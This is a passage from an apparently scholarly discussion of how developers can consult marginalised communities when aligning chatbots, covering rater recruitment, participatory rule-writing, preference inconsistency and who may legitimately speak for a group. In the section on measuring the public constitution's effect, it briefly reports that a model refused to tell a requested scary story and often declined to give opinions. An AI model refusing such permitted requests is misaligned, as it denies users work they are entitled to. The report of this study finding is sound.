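Local organisations can reach people whom survey companies miss. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) describes Samiksha, a test of health chatbots in India. The team consulted five civil-society organisations and paid 15 speakers of Hindi, Kannada or Malayalam to write questions and judge the answers. Many such organisations already work with low-income and rural people, understand what they mean, and stay in touch with them after a project ends. The organisations are short of time, so the team asked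 them only for brief interviews.

Recruiters tend to find the best-connected people first. All 15 of Samiksha's workers used chatbots regularly, none was older than 36, and 14 had studied beyond high school. Its information about the poorest patients may therefore have come mainly from the organisations. For *Toward Cultural Alignment*, Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026) recruited 19 people from five African communities through local collaborators and professional contacts. None was over 44, and older people might well have judged forms of address differently.

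Suppose the developer has $3,000 to spend on M. Recruiting a member through a website costs $50, but everyone who signs up is fluent in the region's main language. Recruiting through village associations costs $150 per person and can reach any member. Both prices include the same participant fee, and the rest of the $150 pays for travel and an interpreter. As before, a third of M's members are fluent, and 50% of them accept the blunt reply, compared with 20% of the others.

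| How the developer spends $3,000 | Members asked | Average estimate for M | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website only | 60, all fluent | 50% | 21 points |
| Associations only | 20, chosen at random | 30% | 10 points |
| Both, weighted by fluency | 15 fluent and 15 others | 30% | 8 points |

The website reaches three times as many people as the associations but produces twice the error. The combination works best because the developer saves money on the members who are easy to reach and spends it on the rest. A random sample of two or three members would be about as accurate as a stand-in that is off by 30 points. All three samples here are much larger than that.

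The second row of the table assumes that the associations let the developer choose people at random. If the associations nominated their own contacts instead, and 15 of the 20 were fluent, the average estimate would be about 43%. The developer could correct this by weighting for fluency, but could not correct for an association that nominated only families friendly to its leaders. Using several associations, reserving places for elders and drawing names by lot would reduce that risk, but would take longer to organise.

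### Choosing the questions

Developers who choose the questions themselves save time but may miss what matters most to community members. *STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) tried to limit this problem in eight video discussions run by Google DeepMind. The 44 participants came from four groups in the United States: women, Latino people, African Americans and Southeast Asian people. Experts on online abuse listed hurtful themes for each group, and a language model generated conversations about them. The researchers then picked six to ten conversations per session, leaving out harmless and very abusive ones so that participants would have something to debate.

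This preparation kept each discussion to 90 minutes and spared participants the worst material. It also limited the subject to hurtful speech. Each community had two sessions with different participants. In the first, the moderator asked what the examples had missed, and the researchers used the answers when choosing examples for the second. Asking this takes a few minutes, and the developer could learn that M's members care more about a missing greeting than about bluntness.

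*CALMA* (Soni, Raman and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gave participants more freedom, with no list of values or prepared topics. Participants learn the method, talk to a chatbot about whatever they like, label the qualities they notice in its answers, and discuss which ones matter. Two groups used the process to judge a chatbot for teaching history, one of students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and one of professionals from India. The MIT group asked about subjects such as the assassination of Malcolm X, and the Indian group asked about colonial rule and Kashmir.

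Both groups labelled some answers "bias" but meant different things by it. The Indian group mostly meant religious and colonial bias, while the MIT group was more concerned with race and cultural framing. A developer who only counted labels would have mistaken the shared label for agreement. Opinions also varied within the groups. Some MIT participants described a paragraph about Thanksgiving as "factual", while others called it "racially biased" or an "American viewpoint".

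This freedom means that participants need training. Until the researchers improved the instructions, early participants produced labels such as "summary" and "conclusion", which describe the form of an answer rather than its values. Neither group was a representative sample, and people with less education or less experience of chatbots might need even more training.

Samiksha falls between these approaches. The civil-society organisations suggested what people ask about health, and the workers wrote questions based on their own lives. A developer could do the same with M by asking an association which situations are common and letting members write the requests.

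### Collecting judgments and reasons

STELA's participants rated each chatbot response for appropriateness on a seven-point scale, explained their rating in writing, discussed the response with the group and rated it again. Each person received $150 for about two hours, or $6,600 for all 44, not counting the moderator, the experts and the recruitment company. Samiksha paid by the task, at 10 rupees for writing or adapting a question and 20 for judging a response, so 1,000 judgments cost 20,000 rupees. Paying by the task makes a budget predictable, but it may encourage people to rush and leave out their reasons.

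Those reasons can reveal problems that a rating cannot. In one STELA conversation, a chatbot blamed the shortage of African Americans in technology on unequal access to computers and the internet. A participant called the answer "partly correct" but objected that it left out the poorer services that states provide to Black schools. A developer who saw only a middling score might have concluded that the tone was wrong.

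The study by Ochieng and colleagues shows how much community members notice and how often they disagree. Hausa, Kikuyu, Luo, AmaXhosa and Xichangana participants from Nigeria, Kenya, South Africa and Mozambique judged 199 illustrated stories that AI models had written about everyday life with diabetes. Each person practised on 20 stories, then scored roughly 40 stories about their own community from 0 to 100 and marked the words and parts of images that influenced their scores. A Xichangana participant objected to a patient wearing a hat in a hospital, which people there consider disrespectful. An AmaXhosa participant noticed that a story described a traditional dance as food.

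Agreement about the overall scores was good among the Hausa participants (0.81, where 1 is perfect), moderate in three communities (0.60–0.63) and poor among the Xichangana participants (0.33). But the Xichangana participants gave nearly all the stories low scores, with an average of 24.5, and disagreed mainly about how bad each one was. A developer who discarded their ratings for low agreement would have lost their shared judgment that the stories were generally bad. The study had only about four people per community, so it couldn't show whether disagreements followed age, region or religion.

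Each community then held three discussions of about two hours. The first covered stories participants had agreed on, and the second covered stories they had differed on. Participants could change their interpretation or keep it, so they could explain their disagreements without being forced into a consensus. For M, we might learn from a meeting like this that fluent members find the blunt reply efficient and others find it cold.

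Ochieng and colleagues also asked five AI models to score the stories, which would have been a cheap way to extend the participants' work. The models' scores correlated with those of the Luo participants (0.82–0.89), but no model reliably matched the pattern of the AmaXhosa scores. For Xichangana stories, the models' scores were 35–45 points too high. As with simulations, good results for one community did not guarantee good results for another.

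### Writing the rules

Two STELA researchers converted participants' comments into rules. For example, when someone said that a response "came off as judgmental and mean", the researchers wrote that the chatbot should not be rude or judgemental. They merged similar rules from different sessions, which left 38. They then sorted these into categories and did the same with the published rules for Anthropic's Claude, Google DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2.

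| Category | STELA | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 21% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Helpful | 19% | 5% | 17% | 7% |
| Humble about what it knows | 13% | 5% | 4% | 0% |
| Factual | 11% | 2% | 8% | 7% |
| Harmless | 11% | 30% | 38% | 73% |
| Respectful of human rights | 0% | 11% | 0% | 13% |

The participants' rules emphasized impartiality, context and admitting uncertainty more than the developers' rules, which concentrated on avoiding harm. The materials may partly explain this difference. The conversations concerned remarks about the participants' own groups, which would make participants think about prejudice, and none of the examples covered privacy or long-term risks. The lack of rules on privacy and long-term risks therefore doesn't show that they thought these subjects unimportant.

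The four communities also differed from each other, but the numbers were small. Consideration for the user accounted for four of the 21 category entries for the women's rules and none of the 21 for the Latino participants' rules. The more specific rules are more useful evidence. Latino participants asked the chatbot not to call undocumented immigrants "illegal aliens", and African American participants did not want it to infer race from skin colour. Specific wording matters for M too, because most city raters don't find the blunt reply rude, so a rule against rudeness would change nothing if they applied it.

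Huang and colleagues let participants write the rules themselves. People submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes through Polis, an online tool where each person votes "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's statements. The researchers removed duplicates and statements that were offensive, unclear or irrelevant, leaving 275. They then ranked these by group-aware consensus:

$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

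Polis sorted participants by how they voted into two opinion groups, one with about two-thirds of the people and the other with about one-third. A statement's score is the share of the larger group that agrees with it multiplied by the share of the smaller group that agrees. If 95% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller one agree, the score is 0.57. The cut-off was about 0.72, so this statement would fail even though 83% of all participants agree with it.

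The formula protects opinion groups that Polis detects, but Polis may not detect a small community as a group. Suppose a panel of 1,000 includes 50 members of M, all in the smaller of two opinion groups, which has 350 people. If everyone in M rejects a statement and 95% of everyone else in each group accepts it, acceptance is 95% in the larger group and 81% in the smaller one. The score is 0.95 × 0.81, or 0.77, and the statement passes. As *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) notes, the process is still a kind of majority rule.

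The final constitution (Anthropic's term for such a list of principles) had 75 clauses. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) prints it beside the company's own 58 principles and estimates that about half of the ideas overlap. The public version puts more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. But it has no equivalent of four Anthropic principles that asked the model to avoid offending people from non-Western or less wealthy cultures. The researchers had offered participants an opening statement about respecting non-Western perspectives and another about the needs of marginalised communities, but neither made it into the constitution.

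Some of the public's clauses can also conflict. One favours courtesy and manners "in every scenario", and another favours clear and concise answers. Neither specifies whether a chatbot should be blunt with M's members, and the researchers left such trade-offs to the model.

### Measuring the effect on the model

To measure the constitution's effect, the researchers trained two models, public and standard, that differed only in their principles. During training, an AI model compared pairs of responses against the principles, and its choices replaced human judgments about harm. The two models scored almost the same on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. The public model relied less on stereotypes in all nine areas of a bias test, including disability. Human raters found no reliable difference in helpfulness and slightly preferred the standard model for harmlessness.

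On OpinionQA, the public model scored 2–3 points lower across the spectrum at matching Americans' political opinions. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion. Individual clauses could also have odd effects, as when one favoring the "least scary" response led the model to refuse to tell a scary story to someone who had requested one. The team had no direct measure of how well either model followed its constitution, and did not break down the votes by demographic group. The experiment therefore shows that public input can change a model with little loss of ability, but not that the result suited any particular community.

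A small community may do better with its own rules than with a vote across the whole region. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Community Models* describes a later framework that lets any group shape an openly available model through its own constitution. For instance, the developer could apply M's rules when someone writes in M's language.

Two other methods reduce the work of drafting. *Chain of Alignment* (Konya, Ovadya and colleagues, 2024) starts with objectives that the public supports and derives detailed rules from them, so M's members could ask for respect towards elders without having to specify every greeting. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) extracts principles from people's choices and the reasons they give, and keeps those that best predict the choices. For general statements of values, it keeps the most central ones as a rough sign of consensus, so it could drop a concern that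 only a few elders raised.

### Taking the result back

Researchers can misunderstand participants whenever they turn comments into rules. STELA's team recruited outside experts to compare the rules with the participants' original words. Experts are easier to schedule than 44 participants, but they can only judge whether a rule matches what someone said, which may not be what the person meant. STELA acknowledges that participants neither proposed the rules nor fully controlled the materials. In the Anthropic project, participants voted on the original statements, and three researchers merged similar ones afterwards.

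The developer could invite some of M's members to a second meeting, read them the draft rules, and show them replies from the chatbot before and after the change. A member might then point out that the new replies greet everyone as an elder. The meeting costs another round of fees and travel, so the developer should set the money aside at the start. If a second meeting is too expensive, a few phone calls would catch some mistakes.

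Developers also have to decide in advance what to do if a community's rule conflicts with the law or human rights. STELA's outside reviewers found some such tensions, and Bergman and colleagues suggest that expert judgment may sometimes have to prevail. If the developer may overrule M's members, the members should know this before they give up their time. A separate question is whether the people at the meeting can authorise anything on M's behalf.

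Bergman and colleagues warn that consultation can be extractive, meaning that a community does the work and the developer gets most of the benefit. Unpaid consultation is the clearest example, and it also favours people who can afford to take part. Ochieng and colleagues gave participants an internet allowance before the study and gift vouchers at the end. Payment alone does not prevent extraction, since a developer could pay M's members well for their stories and then sell a chatbot that still offends them. If the developer also shows members what changed and what did not, they can at least judge whether helping again would be worthwhile.

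### Dividing a budget between groups

A developer with several poorly represented groups has to decide whom to ask first. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, study a project in which an AI model predicts most people's preferences and the developer buys real answers for only some comparisons. Their method, Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition (WAPA), estimates the value of each possible question roughly as follows:

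$$\text{value of asking} \approx \frac{s}{K} \times w \times (U + \varepsilon)^{\rho - 1}$$

Here s is the error that a real answer is expected to remove, K is the number of comparisons per person, and w is the priority the developer gives the person. U measures, from 0 to 1, how accurately the data already represent the person, and ε is a constant set at 0.5. The developer chooses ρ. At ρ = 1, only the size of the improvement and the person's priority matter, while lower values favour people whom the data represent badly. WAPA buys the most valuable answer, updates that person's U, and repeats until the budget is spent.

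Suppose U is 0.9 for a city resident and 0.7 for a member of M, and a real answer would remove the same amount of error for each. At ρ = −5, the answer from M is worth (1.4/1.2)⁶, or about 2.5, times as much as the city resident's. If the developer also gives M double priority, it is worth about five times as much.

Ding and colleagues tested WAPA on simulated people and on existing survey answers. The table shows average accuracy for simulated people from Africa when the budget covered answers to 20% of the comparisons. The priority group was a random tenth of these simulated people.

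| How the developer spends the money | Everyone | Worst-represented tenth | Priority group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys no answers | 81.9 | 77.1 | 81.0 |
| Chooses comparisons at random | 85.5 | 81.8 | 84.9 |
| WAPA, equal priority, ρ = 1 | 90.4 | 87.5 | 90.4 |
| WAPA, double priority for one group, ρ = −5 | 90.2 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

Giving one group priority improved its data by 4 points and did little harm to everyone else's. Without the low ρ, the same priority would have hurt the worst-represented people more, because the favoured tenth received over a third of the budget. Models trained on WAPA's data with these settings achieved 75–86% of the average improvement that a full set of real answers would have brought. The choice of whom to favour affected the trained models much less than the data. When the researchers varied the priorities in two of the collections, the models' accuracy for the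 simulated people used in training changed by at most 0.13 points.

Testing with simulated people also misses a problem that would arise with M. WAPA cannot measure in advance how wrong its predictions are, so it estimates the error by comparing them with predictions from other AI models. Suppose all the models predict a 74% chance that a member of M will accept the blunt reply, when the real chance is 30%. WAPA would estimate a squared error of 0.19, but the true figure is 0.40. For a city resident whose 80% chance the models predict correctly, the error is 0.16. Because the models share the same misconception about M, WAPA's estimates would give little reason to prefer asking M.

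A developer should therefore reserve some money for every group with no answers before using a formula to divide the rest. In pool B, the city and rural majorities already have 1,000 raters between them, so the developer should spend the whole budget on M.

### Answers that are not settled preferences

Even well-chosen members may give answers that do not reflect a real opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues compared the scores PRISM participants gave when they rated the same or nearly the same exchange more than once. In 136 of 683 pairs, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated the same chatbot greeting 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, one person rated two versions of a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 and 0.

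The researchers examined 44 PRISM cases where identical wording received widely different scores. They attributed 25 to people having no real preference, 14 to preferences formed on the spot, four to confusion or careless reading, and one to a real opinion that was still unsettled. These proportions can't be applied to all ratings, because the researchers selected the cases for their inconsistency and classified them by their own judgment. But the causes call for different responses. A developer can ignore a random score for a greeting, but it is useful to know when someone is torn between two reasonable views of a reply.

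Removing inconsistent people flipped some majority verdicts on harm, and it also shifts ratings toward "more harmful". In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of raters scored requests as 13 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would produce a better reward model. They also found that demographic traits explained little or none of the inconsistency, so a developer has no reason to assume that a minority's answers are less stable than anyone else's.

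The developer could run a small consistency check by showing M's members 40 replies and repeating five of them later in a different order, which adds an eighth to the work. The developer should also offer a "no preference" button, because survey answers can shift a lot when people are allowed to say they don't know. Repeating replies cannot reveal that two people use a word differently, as the CALMA groups did with "bias". If M's members take "polite" to mean greeting elders first and city residents take it to mean avoiding insults, both groups could be consistent and still be answering different questions. Asking people to point to the words that influenced them, as Ochieng and colleagues did, would help expose such differences.

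Discussion can help people form a considered opinion, but it can also change the opinion the developer wanted to measure. A confident speaker may persuade the others, and Soni and colleagues warn that group discussions can reproduce the power relations outside the room. The developer should therefore record private ratings before and after the meeting, as STELA did. The earlier ratings are better evidence of how M's members would react to the blunt reply today, while the later ones, together with the reasons, are more useful for writing rules.

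## Who may speak for a community, and what to do when no one may

Suppose the developer spends the $3,000 and asks 15 fluent members of M and 15 others about the blunt reply. Their answers give a fairly good estimate of how many of M's members would accept it. But these people signed up as paid raters. M's other members did not choose them and may never have heard of the project. If the developer announces that M has approved the chatbot's tone, it makes the raters M's spokespeople, which neither they nor M agreed to.

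### How a rater becomes a spokesperson

People can speak for a group without being elected or otherwise formally chosen. Salkin (2021), in *The Conscription of Informal Political Representatives*, argues that an audience makes someone such a representative just by regarding them as speaking for the group. The person need not volunteer or even know about it, and the group need not approve.

During the Montgomery bus boycott in December 1955, for example, the city's mayor asked a delegation of Black residents who their spokesman was. Everyone looked at Martin Luther King Jr., and the mayor told him to come forward. King later wrote that he had neither started the protest nor suggested it.

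Salkin lists four signs that an audience has given someone this role. The developer could easily show all four in how it treats the ten raters from M in pool A.

| What the audience does | What the developer might do |
|---|---|
| Attributes the person's statements to the group | Write in a report that "M accepts the reply 40% of the time" |
| Regards the person as a credible source about the group | Settle an argument about M's manners by reading the ten raters' comments |
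| Relies on the person to learn what the group wants | Set the chatbot's tone for M from the ten raters' answers |
| Invites the person to stand in for the group | Ask one of the ten to attend a design meeting "for M" |

A representative has power because the audience forms its beliefs about the group from what the representative says or does. Each of the ten raters has a lot of this power, since changing one answer moves the estimate for M by 10 percentage points.

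An audience can be wrong about who speaks for whom. Salkin imagines Ambor, a student from Jamaica whose 14 white classmates at an American university expect her to explain what it is like to grow up Black in the United States. The classmates deserve criticism for ignoring what they know about her, but she is still a representative in that room because they will judge Black American students by her answer. Similarly, a rater who ticked the box for M because of one grandparent could influence how the chatbot treats everyone in M.

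In the 2021 article, a person represented a group only if the audience sincerely believed that the person spoke for it. Salkin's 2024 book, *Speaking for Others*, defines a representative by how the audience treats the person. This change matters for AI developers, who may know that ten raters cannot speak for a community and still use their answers as the community's. Such a developer might not have created a representative under the earlier definition, but seems to have created one under the later definition.

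A chatbot's tone is less clearly a political matter. Salkin considers representation political when its subject is suited to broad public discussion because it affects how people coordinate and make decisions together. A chatbot for planning holidays would hardly qualify, but one that people must use to claim a pension probably would.

### What the developer and the raters owe M

Salkin holds that an audience may treat someone as a group's representative only under four conditions. The audience must have good reason to believe that the person knows enough about the group, the person must be willing, and the group must have authorised them or be ready to. Any presumption against choosing that person must also have been answered. Such a presumption arises, for example, when members of a dominant group assume that anyone from a minority can speak for the rest of it.

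The ten raters fail most of this test. Each knows their own view but may know little about people in other villages. They agreed to rate replies, not to represent M, and nobody asked M about it. If the developer belongs to the city majority and chose them only because they come from M, the presumption also applies.

The developer can still use the ratings from M as evidence. To report them honestly, the developer would state that four of ten raters from M accepted the reply and give the margin of error. A larger random sample would narrow that margin, but it would not give anyone in the sample the right to agree to things for the rest of M.

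Representatives also have duties, which grow with their influence. Salkin (2021), in *Democracy within, justice without*, divides the duties of those who speak for oppressed or marginalised groups into two sets. "Democracy within" concerns their relationship with the group. They should consult its members, keep them informed, welcome their criticism and train possible replacements. "Justice without" concerns what they achieve for the group. When the two conflict, the duties to the members come first unless there is a special justification.

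A rater in pool A could do almost none of this. Raters seldom know how a developer will use their answers, and an hour's pay does not cover the cost of visiting M's villages. Salkin does not usually blame people for neglecting duties they don't know they have. People who never wanted the role may also reject its duties if these are degrading or too burdensome, unless the group's need for them is greater. Most of the responsibility therefore returns to the developer, who can tell the raters what their answers are for and pay someone to consult M.

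Influence also does not give a spokesperson the right to make concessions for a group. In 1895, Booker T. Washington told an audience in Atlanta that the wisest Black Americans considered agitation for social equality to be folly. W. E. B. Du Bois criticised him for giving up too much and for failing to consult Black Southerners. According to Salkin, a representative needs the group's authorisation to make concessions. Suppose the developer offers to add M's language to the chatbot if M will put up with blunt replies, and the city teacher who knows M well says that sounds fair. The teacher's approval does not mean that M has agreed, and neither would approval from all thirty paid raters.

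### What could give someone standing

In standard democratic theory, representatives gain their standing through authorisation and accountability. The people they represent choose them, usually by election, and can later remove them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, accountability can also mean that representatives must explain what they did and why.

By this standard, neither the raters nor the teacher can speak for M, because M's members did not choose them and cannot dismiss them. If M has an elected council, the council has a much better claim. People who voted for it because of schools and roads may not have expected it to decide how a chatbot talks, so it should announce the question and hear comments before deciding. An official for a district where M's members are heavily outnumbered would be a poor substitute. Even a properly elected council could misjudge what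 M's members want. Many communities have no council, and the standard theory implies that nobody may speak for them.

Organisations often speak for such people anyway. Oxfam, a charity, had helped firms and governments design debt relief when *The Economist* asked in 2000, "Who elected Oxfam?" Montanaro's *Who Elected Oxfam?* takes the question seriously and applies it to self-appointed representatives, who claim to speak for others without being elected or appointed by an elected office. They can reach people whom elections serve badly, including those affected by another country's decisions. But they may feel more obliged to their donors than to the people they claim to represent.

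Montanaro (2008), in *Self-Authorized Representatives*, judges them by whether they respond to people who lack a voice and whether they give the people affected a real say. The combinations might look like this for M:

| | Gives people a real say | Gives them no say |
|---|---|---|
| Responds to those without a voice | Democratic representation: a language charity takes its proposals to M's villages and changes them when members object | Trustee representation: the teacher asks for gentler replies without consulting anyone |
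| Does not respond to them | Under-representation: M's few wealthy families run a lobby group for themselves | Failed representation: a politician uses M's name to promote a private scheme |

Montanaro acknowledges that a trustee may still be better than no representative. If the teacher persuades the developer to soften the reply, most of M's members will like the chatbot better.

Self-appointed representatives can also gain authorisation afterwards, when people join them, donate to them or endorse them publicly. Such support is weak evidence in M's case, because city donors could fund a charity that M has never heard of. Members can protest by leaving an organisation, but poor people are unlikely to have paid the dues, so they need another way to tell the organisation what they think and get a response.

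Montanaro also draws on the principle that people should influence a decision in proportion to their stake in it. M is 5% of the region but has most of the stake in how the chatbot talks to M's members. That is a good reason to let M decide this question without a vote of the whole region.

### When it matters that the speaker comes from M

Many developers would look for a spokesperson who belongs to M. Political theorists call this descriptive representation, and Mansbridge (1999) gives a conditional defence of it in *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?* A representative from the group is most useful when its members distrust outsiders, or when their interests are "uncrystallized", meaning not yet fully worked out or expressed. Shared identity can also help when people have long doubted that the group's members can govern, or when past discrimination has led members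 to see an institution's decisions as illegitimate.

M's members have had no chance to debate how a chatbot should talk, so their interests here are uncrystallized, and an outsider has no settled position to learn and pass on. If the greetings that elders expect came up in a design meeting, someone from M could answer from experience, while the teacher might not think to raise the subject. Whether the other conditions hold depends on M's history with the city.

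Shared identity matters less for a simple vote. Mansbridge points out that a right-handed politician who fears losing the next election can vote for left-handed people's interests. Similarly, anyone M can hold to its instructions could cast M's vote on the blunt reply.

One or two members are rarely enough for discussion, because they cannot easily convey the range of views in their group. M's population share would give it two seats on a panel of 40. If the developer fills them at random, there is a 56% chance that both go to fluent members or both to the others, so the panel would hear from only one side of M's main division over bluntness. With six seats, the chance of hearing from only one side falls to 9%. But six full votes would give M 15% of the total, so on matters that affect the whole region equally, the six could share two votes.

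Reserved seats have drawbacks. The most serious, according to Mansbridge, is that they encourage essentialism, the belief that all members of a group share some nature that nobody else has. A developer who believes this will treat M's representative as a sample of a uniform group, which is the same representational harm that simulations can cause. M's members may also pay less attention to what their representative does, because they assume that anyone from M is on their side.

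In *Contingent Yes Revisited*, which looks back on the 1999 argument, Mansbridge welcomes research that stresses shared experience as well as visible traits. A member of M who grew up in the city and never learned M's language might then be a weaker choice than someone who married into one of M's villages.

An outsider may be the right person to speak for a group. Salkin allows for this when the group asks for an outsider, when members cannot enter the room where the decision is made, or when speaking up would expose members to serious harm or an unfair burden. An outsider may also be preferable when the audience would unfairly disbelieve a member. If M's members asked the teacher to speak because officials kept dismissing them, their request would give the teacher a claim to speak for them that twenty years of experience could not.

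### Speaking for others, or staying silent

Some feminists think speaking for others is always arrogant and illegitimate. Alcoff (1991), in *The Problem of Speaking for Others*, takes this worry seriously, especially when the speaker is more privileged than the people concerned. A speaker's social position affects how listeners understand what they say, so a well-meaning advocate can reinforce the inequality they oppose. For example, when a city teacher explains M's manners to city engineers, the engineers may learn something true about M but also get more used to asking city people about it.

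Alcoff rejects the general rule that people should speak only for themselves, because what they say about their own lives also affects how others are seen and treated, and because silence leaves the dominant views in place. Likewise, a developer with pool B who declines to guess what M wants leaves the decision to the existing raters.

Alcoff instead recommends that would-be speakers examine why they want to speak, how their position affects what they say, whether they will be accountable for it, and what effects it is likely to have. In the teacher's case, the effects may matter most. The teacher's estimate does some good if it leads the developer to soften the reply and keep looking for members of M, but it could leave M worse off in the long run if the developer stops looking because the teacher seems to know the answer.

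### When a community refuses

M is missing from pool B because nobody recruited its members. Suppose instead that M's council had heard the developer's proposal and said no.

The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, which advocates Indigenous data sovereignty, published the CARE principles for governing Indigenous data in 2019: collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. They address a gap in rules that protect only individuals, under which a company could get valid consent from ten members of a people and still take knowledge that belongs to all of them.

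Free, prior and informed consent is a related standard in the 2007 UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples. Consent is free if nobody has applied pressure, prior if the people decide before the project starts, and informed if they understand its purpose and risks. They must be able to say no. The Declaration addresses states and is not a binding treaty, but a developer could adopt the same standard. The developer would explain to M's council who will use the ratings and for what, and would collect none if the council declined.

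The dispute over Māori speech data shows how a company can bypass a community's control. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, recorded hundreds of hours of speech and kept control of the recordings so that Māori would benefit. OpenAI later trained Whisper, a speech-recognition model, on audio from the internet that included Māori speech. People at Te Hiku objected to the use of the language without Māori consent. A developer could go further and use a language model to predict answers that a community has declined to give.

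One view is that any such prediction overrides the refusal. People may refuse because they don't want a company to profit from knowing them or to imitate them, and an accurate simulation lets it do both. It also weakens their bargaining position. If M's council held out for a promise to keep the chatbot out of schools, a good simulation would let the company go ahead without making the promise.

The opposing view is that people who decline to join a study cannot expect everyone else to stop considering their interests. M's members may have to deal with the chatbot anyway, and a developer who doesn't consider what might offend them will probably offend them more. The developer could learn from a newspaper or the teacher that M dislikes bluntness, without using anything M withheld.

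Which view is more convincing depends on why M refused. If its members were too busy, a rough estimate of their preferences seems acceptable as long as the developer tells them about it. If they objected to a company modelling their views, the developer should not simulate them, but could still let every user choose a tone. If they objected to the chatbot itself, changing its tone would not address their concern, and the developer would have to reconsider releasing it to M. The developer can ask for a reason, but M doesn't have to give one. If M gives none, it is safer to assume that the refusal covers simulation too.

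Someone also needs the authority to refuse. If the council says no and twelve members sign up anyway, the developer could accept them as individuals but not present their ratings as M's. The study should then leave out questions about shared knowledge, such as ceremonial forms of address, because the twelve have no authority to share it on everyone's behalf.

### Who stands in for children

Children are a different case because many studies and rating platforms exclude them, even if they want to take part. OpenAI's recent policies for teenagers are an example of how adults stand in for them. In December 2025, the company added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. It drew on developmental science to write them, and the American Psychological Association gave feedback on a draft. Parents had gained a separate role that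 September, when OpenAI introduced controls that let them link their account to a teenager's, set quiet hours and turn off features such as voice mode.

Developers, experts and parents thus decide different things for teenagers, mostly as trustees rather than delegates. The principles make this explicit by putting teenagers' safety first even when it conflicts with other goals. Acting as a trustee is easier to justify for replies about self-harm, where a psychologist may be better at recognising danger, than for tone. A fifteen-year-old is a better judge of whether a reply sounds patronising. Parents know their own children well, but they may also want to control conversations that a teenager has good reason to keep private.

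Salkin recommends consulting proxies for young children, who may not understand their political interests. This reason for using proxies weakens as children grow older. Researchers can study minors if a parent permits it and the minor agrees, so a developer whose rating platform bars teenagers could look for them through schools or youth groups.

### When no stand-in is acceptable

If nobody has standing to speak for M, the developer still has to decide how the chatbot will behave. One option is to have the chatbot show each new user a blunt reply and a courteous one and ask which they prefer. The developer would then need no estimate of M's preferences, and the 30% of members who accept bluntness could have it.

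A setting hidden in a menu would work worse. If the chatbot starts out blunt and only 40% of the members who reject bluntness find the setting, 42% of all M's members will keep getting replies they find unacceptable. Even a clear question on the first screen can offer only styles that someone has thought of. Members of a family who share a phone may also want different styles.

The developer could also choose a cautious default, such as a gentle reply for everyone who has not asked for a blunt one. But someone would still have to guess what counts as cautious for M. A gentle answer about a dangerous medicine might make the warning easy to miss. If caution means the chatbot refuses to discuss sensitive subjects in M's language, M's members will get worse service than everyone else.

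Limiting the release makes most sense when a mistake could injure someone. For example, a company should not offer medical advice in Tigrinya until fluent readers have checked it. For a service that people depend on, such as a pension office, the developer would also need to provide staff who speak M's language. Withholding the chatbot in M's language would not protect the third of M's members who are fluent in the main language, since they could still use the main-language version, which nobody from M has rated.

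When the likely harm is mild and easy to reverse, the developer could use a provisional stand-in. It could post a notice telling users, in M's language, that nobody from M has rated the chatbot and that its tone is based on one outsider's estimate. The chatbot should stop using the estimate after a fixed period, perhaps six months, unless members of M have reviewed it by then. If the developer can renew the arrangement without that review, it will have little reason to recruit anyone from M.

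M's members also need a way to complain, by phone or through village associations as well as online, and a named person who must reply. Salkin argues that representatives have a stronger duty to make criticism possible later when they cannot consult people in advance, and the same reasoning applies to the developer. Few complaints would be poor evidence that M approves, because, as Salkin warns, agreement is hard to distinguish from the silence that marginalisation produces. The developer should therefore still seek out members before the six months end.

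For the blunt reply, the best of these options is probably to offer a choice on the first screen and reply courteously to anyone who skips it. This option depends least on guesses about M, and the developer could still use it if M's council had refused to let anyone model its members' views.

### What to record

Outsiders can challenge these decisions only if they know about them. CrowdWorkSheets, a documentation framework that Mark Díaz and colleagues published in 2022, is a set of questions for people who build datasets from human ratings. They cover the design of the task, the choice of raters, the platform and pay, the analysis of the ratings, and the release and upkeep of the dataset. For pool B, some of the answers might look like this:

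| Question, in short | Possible answer for pool B |
|---|---|
| Which parts of the task are subjective? | Whether a reply is too blunt |
| Does the pool include the communities that the model may affect? | It has nobody from M, which makes up 5% of the region |
| Did you use demographic traits to select raters? | No, but we recruited only in the main language |
| How do individual ratings relate to the final labels? | We took the majority answer, although 260 of 1,000 raters rejected the reply |
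| Could the ratings go out of date? | Yes, and we will review them in six months |
| Can raters withdraw their data later? | Yes, by phone or email |

These answers would show that M is missing, but not what the developer did about it. The developer should record who stands in for M, in which of Coyne's roles, and who authorised them. It should also note any refusal, the decisions that relied on the stand-in, the expiry date and who handles complaints.

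Pool A has only ten raters from M, so a neighbour might recognise one of them from an age and a village. The developer should leave both out of the public version. If one of the ten later withdraws, the developer should delete that person's ratings and recalculate the estimate for M, which could move from 40% to 33% or 44%.
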